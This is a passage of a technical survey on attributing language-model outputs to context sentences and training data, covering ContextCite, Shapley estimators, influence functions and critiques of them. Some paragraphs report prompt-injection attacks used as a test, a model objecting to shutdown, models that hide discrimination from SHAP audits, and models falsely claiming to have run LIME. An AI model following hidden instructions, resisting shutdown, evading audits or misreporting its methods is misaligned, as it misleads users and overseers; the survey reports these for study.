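Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested ContextCite on up to 1,000 examples each from TyDi QA (questions about whole Wikipedia articles), HotpotQA and CNN/Daily Mail. The main models were Llama 3 8B and Phi-3-mini. In one test, they removed the one, three or five highest-scoring sentences and measured how far the log-probability of a statement fell. In the other, they removed random sets of sentences and calculated the *linear datamodeling score*, which measures how well the sums of the remaining sentences' scores rank the resulting probabilities.

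With 32 evaluations, ContextCite matched or beat leave-one-out, attention weights, gradient size and semantic similarity. On TyDi QA, where the average article has 166 sentences, leave-one-out needs about five times as many evaluations. Attention came close to ContextCite on Llama 3 but did poorly on Phi-3-mini. ContextCite also did better in a smaller test on Llama 3 70B. However, the linear datamodeling score somewhat favours ContextCite, which fits its scores to the same kind of random removals that the metric uses.

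Prompt injection, in which a model follows an instruction that an attacker hid in a document, provides a test where the cause of the output is known. ContextCite gave the highest score to the hidden instruction in 90 of 91 successful attacks on Llama 3 8B. On Phi-3-mini it did so for 90% of handwritten attacks and 85% of automatically optimised ones, though these sets had only about 20 examples each. In one apparent failure, ContextCite attributed a refusal to a sentence about a protester's self-immolation. That explanation may have been correct, because the model refused the article even without the attack.

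Sparsity is a less safe assumption for words than for sentences. When Cohen-Wang and colleagues scored words instead of sentences, the scores were worse at predicting the effect of removing them. They suggest that a statement may depend on many words, and that words depend more strongly on one another than sentences do. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (2025) nevertheless applies the same sparse regression to single tokens.

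### How ContextCite's scores differ from Shapley values

ContextCite keeps each sentence with probability one half, so every coalition is equally likely. Without the penalty and with a large enough sample, each coefficient is the average value of the coalitions that contain the sentence minus the average value of those that don't. ContextCite therefore estimates a Banzhaf value, as TokenSHAP's difference of averages does, and then shrinks it. If the formula above uses equal weights averaged over the sample, the penalty shrinks every score by $2\lambda$ and sets scores smaller than that to zero. The scores may not add up to the total effect of the context.

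The difference matters most for repeated information. When ten sentences all state the answer, as in the earlier example, each has a Shapley value of 1/10 but a Banzhaf value of only 1/512. A random half of the document lacks all ten about once in 1,024 draws, so 32 coalitions will probably include no such case, and ContextCite will then give all ten a score of zero. In a 100-sentence document, Leverage SHAP's sampling would remove all ten in about one coalition in twelve. Cohen-Wang and colleagues also expect their linear fit to fail when many sentences contain the same information.

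Even so, ContextCite found more influential sentences than KernelSHAP did in the paper's comparison, especially with few evaluations. The comparison measured how far the log-probability fell after removing each method's top sentences. This measure favours identifying a few important sentences over dividing credit accurately, so the result doesn't show that ContextCite's scores are closer to the Shapley values.

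### Influence functions

The players can also be training examples. The question is then how the model's response would change if the training data contained one more copy of a particular text, or one fewer. Answering it directly means training the model again for every text. Influence functions estimate the answer from the model as it is:

$$\mathcal{I}_f(z) = -\nabla_\theta f(\theta)^{\top}\, H^{-1}\, \nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}(z,\theta).$$

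Here $\theta$ denotes the model's parameters, $f$ is the quantity to explain, such as the log-probability of a response, and $\mathcal{L}(z,\theta)$ is the model's loss on the training text $z$. The gradient on the right gives the direction in which $z$ moves the parameters. The Hessian $H$, the matrix of second derivatives of the average training loss, measures how strongly the rest of the data limits movement in each direction. The gradient on the left converts the resulting change in the parameters into a change in $f$.

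For example, a model with one parameter might predict the average of four numbers, currently 10, using half the squared error as its loss. Adding the number 20 gives a gradient of −10, and $H$ is 1, so the influence on the parameter is 10. Multiplying this by the new number's weight of 1/4 gives a predicted rise of 2.5. The average actually rises by 2, to 12, so the formula overestimates the rise by 0.5. With a thousand numbers, the error would be negligible.

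For a large model, $H$ is impractical to store or invert. It has one row and one column per parameter, so a model with 7 billion parameters has a Hessian with $4.9 \times 10^{19}$ entries. Inverting it would take on the order of $3 \times 10^{29}$ operations, or about 80 million years on the processor from the earlier examples. The older alternative, an iterative method called LiSSA, avoids storing the matrix but can need thousands of steps for each response, and each step takes at least as much computation as a gradient.

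The inverse may not even exist, because many settings of a large network's parameters can fit the data equally well. Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023), in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, therefore replace $H$ with $G + \lambda I$, where $G$ approximates the Hessian but never has negative curvature, and the damping term $\lambda I$ guarantees an inverse. This slightly changes what is estimated, from what a new training run would produce to how the parameters would move to fit the added text while staying close to the trained model.

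### The Kronecker-factored approximation

Grosse and colleagues make the inverse manageable with EK-FAC, short for eigenvalue-corrected Kronecker-factored approximate curvature. It treats the layers as independent, so each layer has its own, smaller matrix. At a single token, the gradient of a layer's weights is a product of two vectors: the layer's input $a$ and the gradient $s$ at its output. If the two vary independently, the layer's matrix splits into two small ones,

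$$G_\ell \approx \mathbb{E}[aa^{\top}] \otimes \mathbb{E}[ss^{\top}] = A \otimes S,$$

where $\otimes$, the Kronecker product, multiplies every entry of $A$ by the whole of $S$. The inverse of this product is $A^{-1} \otimes S^{-1}$, so it is enough to invert $A$ and $S$ separately.

A layer with 4,096 inputs and 16,384 outputs has 67 million weights. Its full matrix would have $4.5 \times 10^{15}$ entries, while $A$ and $S$ together have 285 million. EK-FAC corrects part of the error by keeping the directions that $A$ and $S$ define but measuring the curvature along each one separately. For this layer, the stored matrices take about five times as much memory as the weights. Fitting happens once per model, and each new response then needs only a few matrix multiplications.

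On a model with 810 million parameters, EK-FAC was about as accurate as LiSSA. In tests on small networks, it was orders of magnitude faster when estimating influences for several outputs. Grosse and colleagues measured accuracy by comparing the estimates with answers to the modified question about staying close to the trained model. They did not test how well those answers predict the effects of real training.

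Grosse and colleagues also included only the weights of the multilayer perceptron (MLP) layers, leaving out attention. *Scalable Multi-Stage Influence Function for Large Language Models via Eigenvalue-Corrected Kronecker-Factored Parameterization* (2025) measured the effect of this omission on a small language model. Using only the MLP layers lowered the accuracy score from 0.612 to 0.523 and reduced the time for the pairwise calculations from 3.6 to 2.6 seconds. The paper also extends the method to models that are pre-trained and then fine-tuned, whereas Grosse and colleagues had analysed only pre-trained models.

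Even when the inverse takes little computation, influence functions still require a gradient for every training text under consideration. Computing these gradients for the whole training set takes as much computation as pre-training, and the simplest procedure repeats it for each response. Grosse and colleagues tried two ways to reduce this work. One keeps only the 10,000 texts that share the most distinctive words with the response and its prompt. This filter can discard some of the most interesting cases, such as texts that express the same idea in different words.

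The other way is to search unfiltered texts for many responses at once, so that each training gradient can be reused for all of them. Compressing the responses' gradients lets hundreds fit in memory with negligible error. With these savings, Grosse and colleagues applied influence functions to models of up to 52 billion parameters and searched at least 10 million texts for most of their experiments.

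Influence was less concentrated among training texts than ContextCite's results for context sentences might suggest. On a 22-billion-parameter model, the top 1% of texts accounted for 12% to 52% of total positive influence, depending on the response. A method that kept only a handful of texts would therefore miss much of the explanation.

### Projecting the gradients

Choe, Ahn and colleagues (2024), in *What is Your Data Worth to GPT?*, compress the training gradients so that a user can store them and reuse them for every later response. If $P$ is a matrix that maps a gradient to a much shorter vector, and $g_{\text{test}}$ and $g_{\text{train}}$ are the gradients for the response and the training text, the influence becomes

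$$(P g_{\text{test}})^{\top}\,(P H P^{\top})^{-1}\,(P g_{\text{train}}),$$

with the sign reversed because both gradients are of the loss. The Hessian shrinks along with the gradients, and explaining a new response becomes a search through stored vectors.

But an ordinary projection matrix for 8 billion parameters and vectors of about 4,000 numbers would take 128 terabytes. Choe and colleagues' method, LoGra, uses the same product structure as EK-FAC. It projects a layer's input and output gradient separately, then multiplies the short vectors, so it never has to compute the full gradient. In the layer described above, projecting each to 64 numbers reduces the gradient from 67 million numbers to 4,096. For the 8-billion-parameter model, LoGra's projection matrices take about 1 gigabyte.

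Damping already suppresses much of the information that the projection discards. It scales the contribution of a direction with curvature $\lambda_i$ by $\lambda_i/(\lambda_i+\lambda)$, where $\lambda$ is the damping strength, so a direction whose curvature is a hundredth of $\lambda$ keeps about 1% of its contribution. One version of LoGra uses a projection designed to drop these low-curvature directions.

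On Llama 3 8B Instruct and a data set of a billion tokens, LoGra processed up to 6,500 times as much data per second as EK-FAC and used a fifth of the memory. Part of that gain probably comes from reading stored gradients instead of recomputing them. Storing them still requires one pass over the data, which would take about four days on the earlier processor. As with a trained explainer, this initial work saves computation overall only if many explanations are needed. Choe and colleagues checked accuracy by retraining small models. For the large ones, they examined whether the top-ranked training texts resembled the response, which is a weaker test because similar texts may not have caused the response.

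### Shapley values for training data without retraining

Influence functions approximate leave-one-out retraining, so they also assign low scores to training examples that have near-duplicates. Shapley values handle duplicates better, but each evaluation here requires fine-tuning a model on a subset of the data. With 1,000 examples and 100 sampled orders, that is 100,000 fine-tuning runs, which would take about ten weeks at one minute per run.

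Wang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Helpful or Harmful Data?*, replace fine-tuning with a formula. Their method, FreeShap, describes each example by the gradient of the pre-trained model's outputs and measures the similarity of two examples by the product of their gradients. The resulting table of similarities $K$ is the *empirical neural tangent kernel*. The prediction for an input $x$ after training on a subset $S$ is then approximately

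$$f_S(x) = K(x, X_S)^{\top}\, K(X_S, X_S)^{-1}\, Y_S,$$

where $X_S$ and $Y_S$ are the subset's inputs and labels. FreeShap computes $K$ once for all the examples. It still uses ordinary permutation sampling, but for each subset it only has to take the relevant rows and columns of $K$ and solve a regression. With 1,000 examples and two classes, the largest regression takes around 8 billion operations, far fewer than one forward pass of a 7-billion-parameter model on a long prompt.

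The scores describe this regression rather than actual fine-tuning. Wang and colleagues cite earlier work in which the regression and fine-tuning performed similarly, but the approximation could fail when fine-tuning changes the model a lot.

They also argue that Shapley values are more likely than leave-one-out scores to keep the same sign when the other training examples change. Their proof compares upper bounds on the chance of a wrong sign, and it assumes that an example matters less as the data set grows. A smaller upper bound doesn't guarantee a smaller chance, but their experiments supported the claim.

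### Whether small models predict data influence in larger ones

All of these calculations would take less computation on a smaller model. *Small-to-Large Generalization* tested whether small models' results match those of larger ones by training language models of different sizes on the same ten data distributions and comparing their losses on six test sets. Models with 57 million parameters took 175 times less computation to train than the largest, which had 760 million, but their losses generally put the training distributions in a similar order. The orders sometimes agreed even when the small models' answers were no better than guesses. For models trained with 370 times less computation than the largest, the agreement weakened on two question-answering sets, SQuAD and TriviaQA.

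These comparisons concern whole data distributions, not single training texts. The study tested scores for individual examples only on image classifiers. On ImageNet, attribution scores from models up to 1,000 times smaller predicted the large model's behaviour almost as well as its own did, with linear datamodeling scores of 0.19 and 0.21 respectively. Both figures are low, so even the large model's own attribution scores predicted its behaviour poorly. In a language experiment that used such scores to select training data, the benefit began to shrink once the small model's training took a quarter of the large model's computation.

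Grosse and colleagues found a much larger change with scale. They traced a response in which an AI assistant objected to being shut down. For the 810-million-parameter model, the 20 most influential texts shared short phrases with the response but had little to do with its meaning. For the 52-billion-parameter model, the top texts shared few words with the response but had a common theme of wanting to survive.

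Both results can be right, because a small model may learn which collections of text are useful for a task without learning from the same passages in the same way as a large one. Also, the largest language model in *Small-to-Large Generalization* is smaller than the smallest one that Grosse and colleagues examined. A small model may therefore be good enough to choose between data sets, but there is little evidence that it can identify the training texts that influenced a particular response from a much larger model.

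## How approximation error is measured and what it does to explanations

An approximate attribution score can fall short in three ways. It may be far from the exact Shapley value, the exact value may misrepresent how the model responds to its input, or the score may have neither problem and still not help the person reading it. Research on faster estimators mostly measures the distance from the exact value, so a small reported error does not rule out the other two problems.

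### Where benchmarks get their exact values

To measure an estimator's error, researchers need exact Shapley values for comparison. Thies and colleagues evaluated every coalition for games with up to 25 players. With 25 players, one explanation takes 34 million evaluations, or 39 days at 0.1 seconds each, so this is practical only for much faster models. For larger tabular games, they explained tree models, whose exact values can be calculated with a formula. They also built synthetic games from randomly chosen interactions, so they knew the exact values in advance. For CLIP, they had no exact values, so they used faithfulness tests instead.

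The larger benchmark games therefore mostly come from models with a convenient structure, which may also suit some estimators. Thies and colleagues acknowledge that their tabular games may favour their method, because the explained model and the surrogate are often both boosted trees. The method kept its advantage on other kinds of model, including vision and language transformers, but exact values for those are available only for small inputs.

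Results on 14 or 16 players may not carry over to a thousand tokens. With 100 evaluations per player, an estimator samples about 9% of the coalitions of a 14-token film review. For 1,000 tokens, the same rule gives 100,000 evaluations, which cover a fraction of only about 10^-296 of the coalitions. The number of possible three-way interactions also grows, from 364 to 166 million, so a surrogate that could include all of them in the small game can include only some in the large one, chosen without knowing which matter. Long documents also contain more repetition than short excerpts. Any of these differences could change which estimator is best. Rundel and colleagues leave open whether ShapleyOG's advantage persists with very large budgets and numbers of players.

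For a long prompt, a user can compare the cheap estimate $\hat\phi$ with a long run of permutation sampling, $\phi^{\text{ref}}$. If the two runs are independent, then

$$\mathbb{E}\,\|\hat\phi - \phi^{\text{ref}}\|^2 = \mathbb{E}\,\|\hat\phi - \phi\|^2 + \mathbb{E}\,\|\phi^{\text{ref}} - \phi\|^2,$$

because permutation sampling is unbiased. The measured error is too large by the variance of the reference, which the user can estimate from the sampled orders and subtract.

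### What the error measures reward

The most common measure in these benchmarks is relative squared error,

$$\frac{\sum_i (\hat\phi_i - \phi_i)^2}{\sum_i \phi_i^2}.$$

The normalized error is 0 for a perfect estimate and 1 for a method that gives every player zero. Kendall's rank correlation is the share of pairs of players that the estimate puts in the right order minus the share it puts in the wrong order. Top-$k$ recovery is the share of the $k$ highest-scoring players that the estimate also ranks in its top $k$.

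The table shows these measures for three estimates for "not bad film", whose exact scores are 2.5, −0.5 and 0. The first two estimates come from earlier examples.

| Estimate | not | bad | film | Relative squared error | Rank correlation | Top word correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three rotated orders | 1.33 | 0.67 | 0 | 0.42 | 0.33 | Yes |
| KernelSHAP, five coalitions | 1.33 | −1.67 | 2.33 | 1.26 | 0.33 | No |
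| Exact scores, halved | 1.25 | −0.25 | 0 | 0.25 | 1 | Yes |

The first two estimates have the same rank correlation, but the KernelSHAP estimate ranks the wrong word first and has a larger squared error than assigning every word a score of zero. Halving the exact scores preserves their ranking but makes their sizes wrong, which would matter if the scores determined payments.

Squared error depends mostly on the largest scores. Suppose one sentence in a prompt has a score of 1 and each of the other 99 has a score of 0.01. An estimate that sets all 99 to zero has a relative squared error of just under 1%, yet it misses half of the total effect. Rank correlation gives the order of small scores as much weight as the order of large ones. If an estimate ranks the top five of 100 sentences perfectly and puts the other 95 in random order, its expected correlation is only about 0.1, even if those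 95 have almost no effect.

The reported error also depends on how researchers average the errors. Rundel and colleagues use the geometric mean, which keeps a few games with large errors from dominating the result. But if nine explanations have an error of 0.0001 and the tenth has an error of 1, the geometric mean is 0.00025, while the ordinary mean is 0.1. The ordinary mean would be more informative to a user who receives the tenth explanation. Rundel and colleagues report that ordinary means lead to the same conclusions in their experiments.

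### Rankings that change from run to run

Users are most likely to notice sampling error when they explain the same input twice and get different rankings. In Yang and colleagues' study of Yelp reviews, two KernelSHAP runs shared only two or three of their top five tokens, even with 2,000 coalitions each.

Close scores make this likely. Suppose two players' exact scores differ by $\Delta$, and their estimates have independent, normally distributed errors with standard error $s$. One run then puts them in the wrong order with probability

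$$\Phi\!\left(-\frac{\Delta}{\sqrt{2}\,s}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. For scores of 0.10 and 0.08 and a standard error of 0.02, the probability is 24%, and two runs disagree about the order 36% of the time. With four times as many evaluations, the standard error falls to 0.01 and two runs still disagree 14% of the time. In a long prompt, many tokens may have scores this close.

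Fixing the random seed makes the ranking repeatable without making it more accurate. Benchmark averages don't show how stable a single ranking is. Rundel and colleagues ran each game with 30 seeds but report the estimators' average errors and average ranks. Thies and colleagues report the standard error of the mean over 30 explained inputs, which would shrink with more inputs even if each explanation stayed just as noisy.

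A user who wants to know whether one player really matters more than another needs the uncertainty of the difference. ShapleyOG provides this, because its Gaussian process returns a covariance matrix $\Sigma$ for the Shapley values along with the estimates. The variance of the difference between players $i$ and $j$ is

$$\Sigma_{ii} + \Sigma_{jj} - 2\,\Sigma_{ij}.$$

The last term can matter because scores that must add up to a fixed total often have errors in opposite directions. With only two players, an error of +0.1 for one means an error of −0.1 for the other. The standard error of the difference is then $2s$, compared with $1.4s$ for independent errors.

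An explanation could show players as tied when their scores differ by less than about two standard errors, instead of giving each its own rank or shade of colour. ShapleyOG's error bars depend on its assumptions about how similar coalitions behave. The main experiments tested the accuracy of its estimates, not how often its error bars contain the exact value.

### Insertion and deletion tests

When exact values are unavailable, researchers often test scores against the model's behaviour. A deletion test removes players from the full input, from highest score to lowest, and records the output after each step. An insertion test starts with an empty input and adds the players in the same order. With a good ranking, the output should fall quickly during deletion and rise quickly during insertion, so the area under the output curve should be small for deletion and large for insertion.

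The two tests can disagree even on the phrase "not bad film". The table compares the exact Shapley ranking with the leave-one-out ranking and uses the sum of the outputs as the area.

| Ranking | Outputs during deletion | Sum | Outputs during insertion | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley: not, film, bad | 2, −4, −4, 0 | −6 | 0, −1, −1, 2 | 0 |
| Leave-one-out: not, bad, film | 2, −4, 0, 0 | −2 | 0, −1, 2, 2 | 3 |

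The Shapley ranking scores better on the deletion test, and the leave-one-out ranking scores better on the insertion test. For CLIP, Thies and colleagues used the area between the insertion and deletion curves, which here would be 6 for the Shapley ranking and 5 for leave-one-out. Even an exact Shapley estimate would score worse on the insertion test in this example, so a worse score on such a test doesn't show that an estimate is inaccurate.

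These tests use only the order of the scores, so they can't detect an error that halves every score. They also evaluate only one sequence of coalitions, and the shortened inputs in that sequence may be as unnatural as those used to compute the scores.

Tests on random coalitions, like those for ContextCite and proxy models, use the sizes of the scores, but their results depend on how the researcher draws the coalitions. If every coalition is equally likely, Banzhaf values give the best possible additive prediction of the output, so these tests favour them over exact Shapley values.

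### Kumar and colleagues on duplicated features

Some critics argue that even exact Shapley values are poor explanations. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues, 2020) shows that the scores depend on which features count as players, even when that choice makes no difference to the model.

In the earlier example of a question and two documents that each contain the answer, the question gets 2/3 and each document gets 1/6. If the second document is a copy of the first, deleting it leaves the model's answer the same, but the question and the remaining document now get 1/2 each. Kumar and colleagues make this point with two perfectly correlated features. They note that two fairness audits of the same model could produce different numbers, depending on whether they include a feature that duplicates a sensitive one.

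One reply is to group the copies and use Owen values, as with the publishers' documents. This keeps the question's score at 1/2. Frye and colleagues instead count only the orders in which causes enter before their effects, so the original always enters before its copy and the copy gets zero. If these orders all count equally, the question still gets 2/3 and the original document gets 1/3, although Kumar and colleagues say the other scores are unaffected. Both replies require the user to know which features are copies, and Kumar and colleagues consider this reliance on prior knowledge a significant limitation.

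Another of their examples is a model that multiplies independent inputs, each with an average of zero. Its expected output is zero unless all the inputs are known, so the inputs always get equal scores. If the inputs are 0.1 and 10, the output is 1 and each input gets a score of 0.5. Equal scores are reasonable if the user wants to know why the output differs from its average, since both inputs were necessary, but they don't help a user who wants to know which input to change. Increasing the first input by 0.1 would double the output, while the same increase in the second would raise it by only 1%.

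Kumar and colleagues also describe an attack by Slack and colleagues, who built models that discriminate on real inputs but behave differently on the unfamiliar masked inputs that KernelSHAP creates. The explanations therefore make the models look fair. Using more coalitions wouldn't reveal the discrimination, because the exact Shapley values under the same masking rule would also be misleading.

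### Huang and Marques-Silva on irrelevant features

Huang and Marques-Silva base their objection on a logical definition of relevance. A set of features is sufficient if fixing them at their current values guarantees the prediction, whatever values the other features take. A feature is relevant if it belongs to at least one sufficient set that would stop being sufficient without any one of its members. *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that exact Shapley values can be nonzero for irrelevant features and zero for relevant ones, even in the same explanation.

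*Explainability is NOT a Game* (2023) describes a decision tree with one irrelevant and three relevant features, in which the irrelevant feature gets the largest absolute Shapley value. A simple spam filter can have the same problem. Suppose the filter flags every message with a link unless the sender passes three identity checks, and it doesn't flag a message with a link because the sender passed all three. Any set of features sufficient for this result must include every check, because the filter would flag the message if the sender failed one. The three checks are also sufficient on their own, so the link is irrelevant.

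The value of a coalition is the chance that the filter flags the message when the features outside it are random, with each outcome equally likely. The link then gets a Shapley value of 17/64 (about 0.27), and each check gets −15/64 (about −0.23). The link has the largest absolute score even though removing it would not change the filter's decision.

A defender of Shapley values could reply that the link's positive score is correct, since links make the filter more likely to flag messages when it is unclear whether the sender passes the checks. *Explainability is NOT a Game* rejects a similar argument based on the sign of the score, because the irrelevant feature plays no role in producing or changing the prediction. This is true for this message, but the Shapley value also averages over cases where the checks have other results. The disagreement is therefore about whether an explanation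 should cover those cases.

The logical definition would also be hard to use on a language model. A short passage rarely guarantees an answer regardless of the rest of the prompt, because an instruction elsewhere to ignore the passage could change the answer. The only sufficient set might be nearly the whole prompt, which would make almost every token relevant.

*A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that Boolean functions with any number of variables can have irrelevant features that outrank relevant ones, so the problem isn't confined to small examples. The paper doesn't show how common the problem is, and it leaves which functions have it to future research.

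### Bilodeau and colleagues on identical scores

Two models can have the same Shapley values at an input and still respond differently to changes in it. Kumar and colleagues give the example of a one-feature model, $f(x) = 2 - (x-1)^2$, where $x$ has a standard normal distribution. The average output is 0 and $f(1) = 2$, so the feature's Shapley value at $x = 1$ is 2. A person might try to increase $x$ because this value is positive, but raising $x$ to 2 would lower the output to 1.

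The model $g(x) = 2x$ also has an average output of 0 and $g(1) = 2$, so its Shapley value is the same. But raising $x$ from 1 to 2 increases its output to 4. Someone who knows only the Shapley value and considers both models equally likely can guess which way the output will move no better than chance.

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau et al., 2022) proves a general result of this kind for attribution methods that are complete (another name for efficiency) and linear (additivity extended to weighted sums of models), such as SHAP and integrated gradients. For moderately rich classes of models, including neural networks, these methods can do no better than random guessing at inferring how the model behaves.

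The same problem arises when the user only deletes words. A second sentiment model that adds 2.5 for "not" and −0.5 for "bad" would have the same Shapley values for "not bad film" as the original model. Deleting "bad" would raise the second model's score from 2 to 2.5 but lower the original's from 2 to −1.

One could reply that the theorem shows only that these methods can fail. If a model is nearly additive for a given prompt, its Shapley values predict the effects of deletions. A user could check whether this holds on a few new coalitions.

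Another reply is to give scores to groups of features as well as to individual features. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) makes a stronger objection to ordinary attributions by proving that they can't represent some extremely simple functions with one group of correlated features, but it also proves a positive result for grouped attributions. The polynomial surrogate with a term for "not bad" is a small example, since it reproduces every coalition's value exactly.

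Bilodeau and colleagues recommend defining the task first and then evaluating the model directly. For the effect of deleting "bad", that means the leave-one-out score of 3, which takes two evaluations. A million evaluations spent on estimating the Shapley value would only bring the estimate closer to −0.5. In general, if $q$ is the quantity that the user needs, then

$$\|\hat\phi - q\| \;\ge\; \|\phi - q\| - \|\hat\phi - \phi\|.$$

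A faster estimator can reduce the last term to zero, but it does not change the distance between the exact Shapley values and the quantity the user needs.

### Asking the model to explain itself

Explaining a language model's answer takes the least compute when the model writes the explanation itself. In *Can we trust LLM Self-Explanations for Entity Resolution?*, Teofili, Firmani and colleagues (2026) tested such self-explanations on entity resolution, the task of deciding whether two records describe the same thing, such as one camera listed by two shops. They used ten data sets and three models: Claude 4.6 Sonnet, ChatGPT-5 and Llama 3.1 8B. Each model gave its answer and scored the parts of the records in the same reply.

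The scores depended heavily on the prompt. Teofili and colleagues compared a plain request, a request for step-by-step reasoning, and a prompt with ten worked examples. The rank correlation between scores from two prompts was often between 0 and 0.5 for Claude and Llama, and averaged about 0.6 for ChatGPT-5. Repeating the experiments with the same settings changed the average results very little, so the differences came from the prompts rather than random sampling.

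The researchers also asked the models how they had calculated the scores. ChatGPT-5 most often claimed to have run LIME and gave its formulas, but in several replies it called the numbers "illustrative placeholders" or the result of a simple rule. Llama named a different method from one record to the next. Claude described a rule of thumb inspired by LIME and said it hadn't run the full algorithm.

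For comparison, Teofili and colleagues used methods that query the model on altered records. LEMON is a version of LIME for this task. CERTA copies values from other records until the model's answer flips, and scores each field by how often it was part of a change that flipped the answer. The study didn't include SHAP.

In a deletion test, the researchers removed between 10% and 90% of the highest-scoring features and measured the area under the model's F1 curve, where lower is better. Self-explanations scored between 0.13 and 0.32, while CERTA and LEMON scored below 0.1. F1 measures agreement with the correct labels, not with the model's original answers. It also ignores correct "no match" answers, so the result depends mostly on how quickly removing features makes the model miss true matches.

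Claude's self-explanations were much less faithful when its answer was wrong, unless the prompt contained worked examples. CERTA and LEMON were about equally faithful whether the answer was right or wrong. This is an important advantage, since users often want an explanation because they suspect a mistake.

Ellmer, the hybrid method that Teofili and colleagues propose, uses self-explanations to decide which features to test:

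1. Ask the model for scores with each of the three prompts.
2. Take the top features from each reply, and keep those that occur most often. By default, Ellmer keeps half of the fields or five single words.
3. If the kept features have less than half of the total score, add more.
4. Run CERTA or LEMON on the kept features only.

The full methods were slightly more faithful than Ellmer, and the difference was statistically significant. With CERTA, the difference in the deletion test averaged 0.01. According to the paper's abstract, Ellmer reduces the cost by up to a factor of ten, while the results section reports that it uses roughly 10 to 100 times fewer tokens.

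The same idea would work with SHAP. Exact Shapley values for five words take 32 evaluations, plus the three self-explanations. But as with AttriBoT's pruning, the method never tests a feature that the first step leaves out. Using three prompts reduces this risk only if the resulting self-explanations don't all omit the same feature.

### Whether the scores help people

Even an accurate score may not be the kind of explanation people want. Kumar and colleagues discuss a beetle that grows long wings only at certain temperatures, and only if it has at least one of two mutations. If a beetle has both mutations, people tend to name the temperature as the cause, since neither mutation was necessary. The Shapley values, 2/3 for the temperature and 1/6 for each mutation, also rank the temperature first, but a reader has to work out that either mutation would have been enough.

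The user studies that Kumar and colleagues cite are discouraging. Kaur and colleagues found that many data scientists misunderstood the output of SHAP's Python package but still used it to decide whether a model was ready for deployment. Weerts and colleagues found no evidence that SHAP helped users judge whether predictions were correct. In a study by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues, people who saw a simple model's workings were better at predicting its output but worse at noticing its large mistakes, apparently because they had too much information.

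At a company that Passi and Jackson observed, managers decided that a model was useful because its most important features matched their intuitions. Approximation error could make this problem worse. If two runs of an estimator rank the features differently, a team could stop at the ranking that looks right, and a noisier estimator produces more rankings to choose from.

None of these studies compared accurate scores with rough ones. The surveys about MExGen and FeatureSHAP asked for preferences and ratings rather than testing what people could do with the explanations. An experiment could give some participants exact Shapley values for short prompts and others estimates from 50 or 500 coalitions, then ask everyone to predict how the model's answer changes when a sentence is removed. It would also need a group that sees no scores, because Weerts and colleagues' result suggests even exact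 scores may not help.
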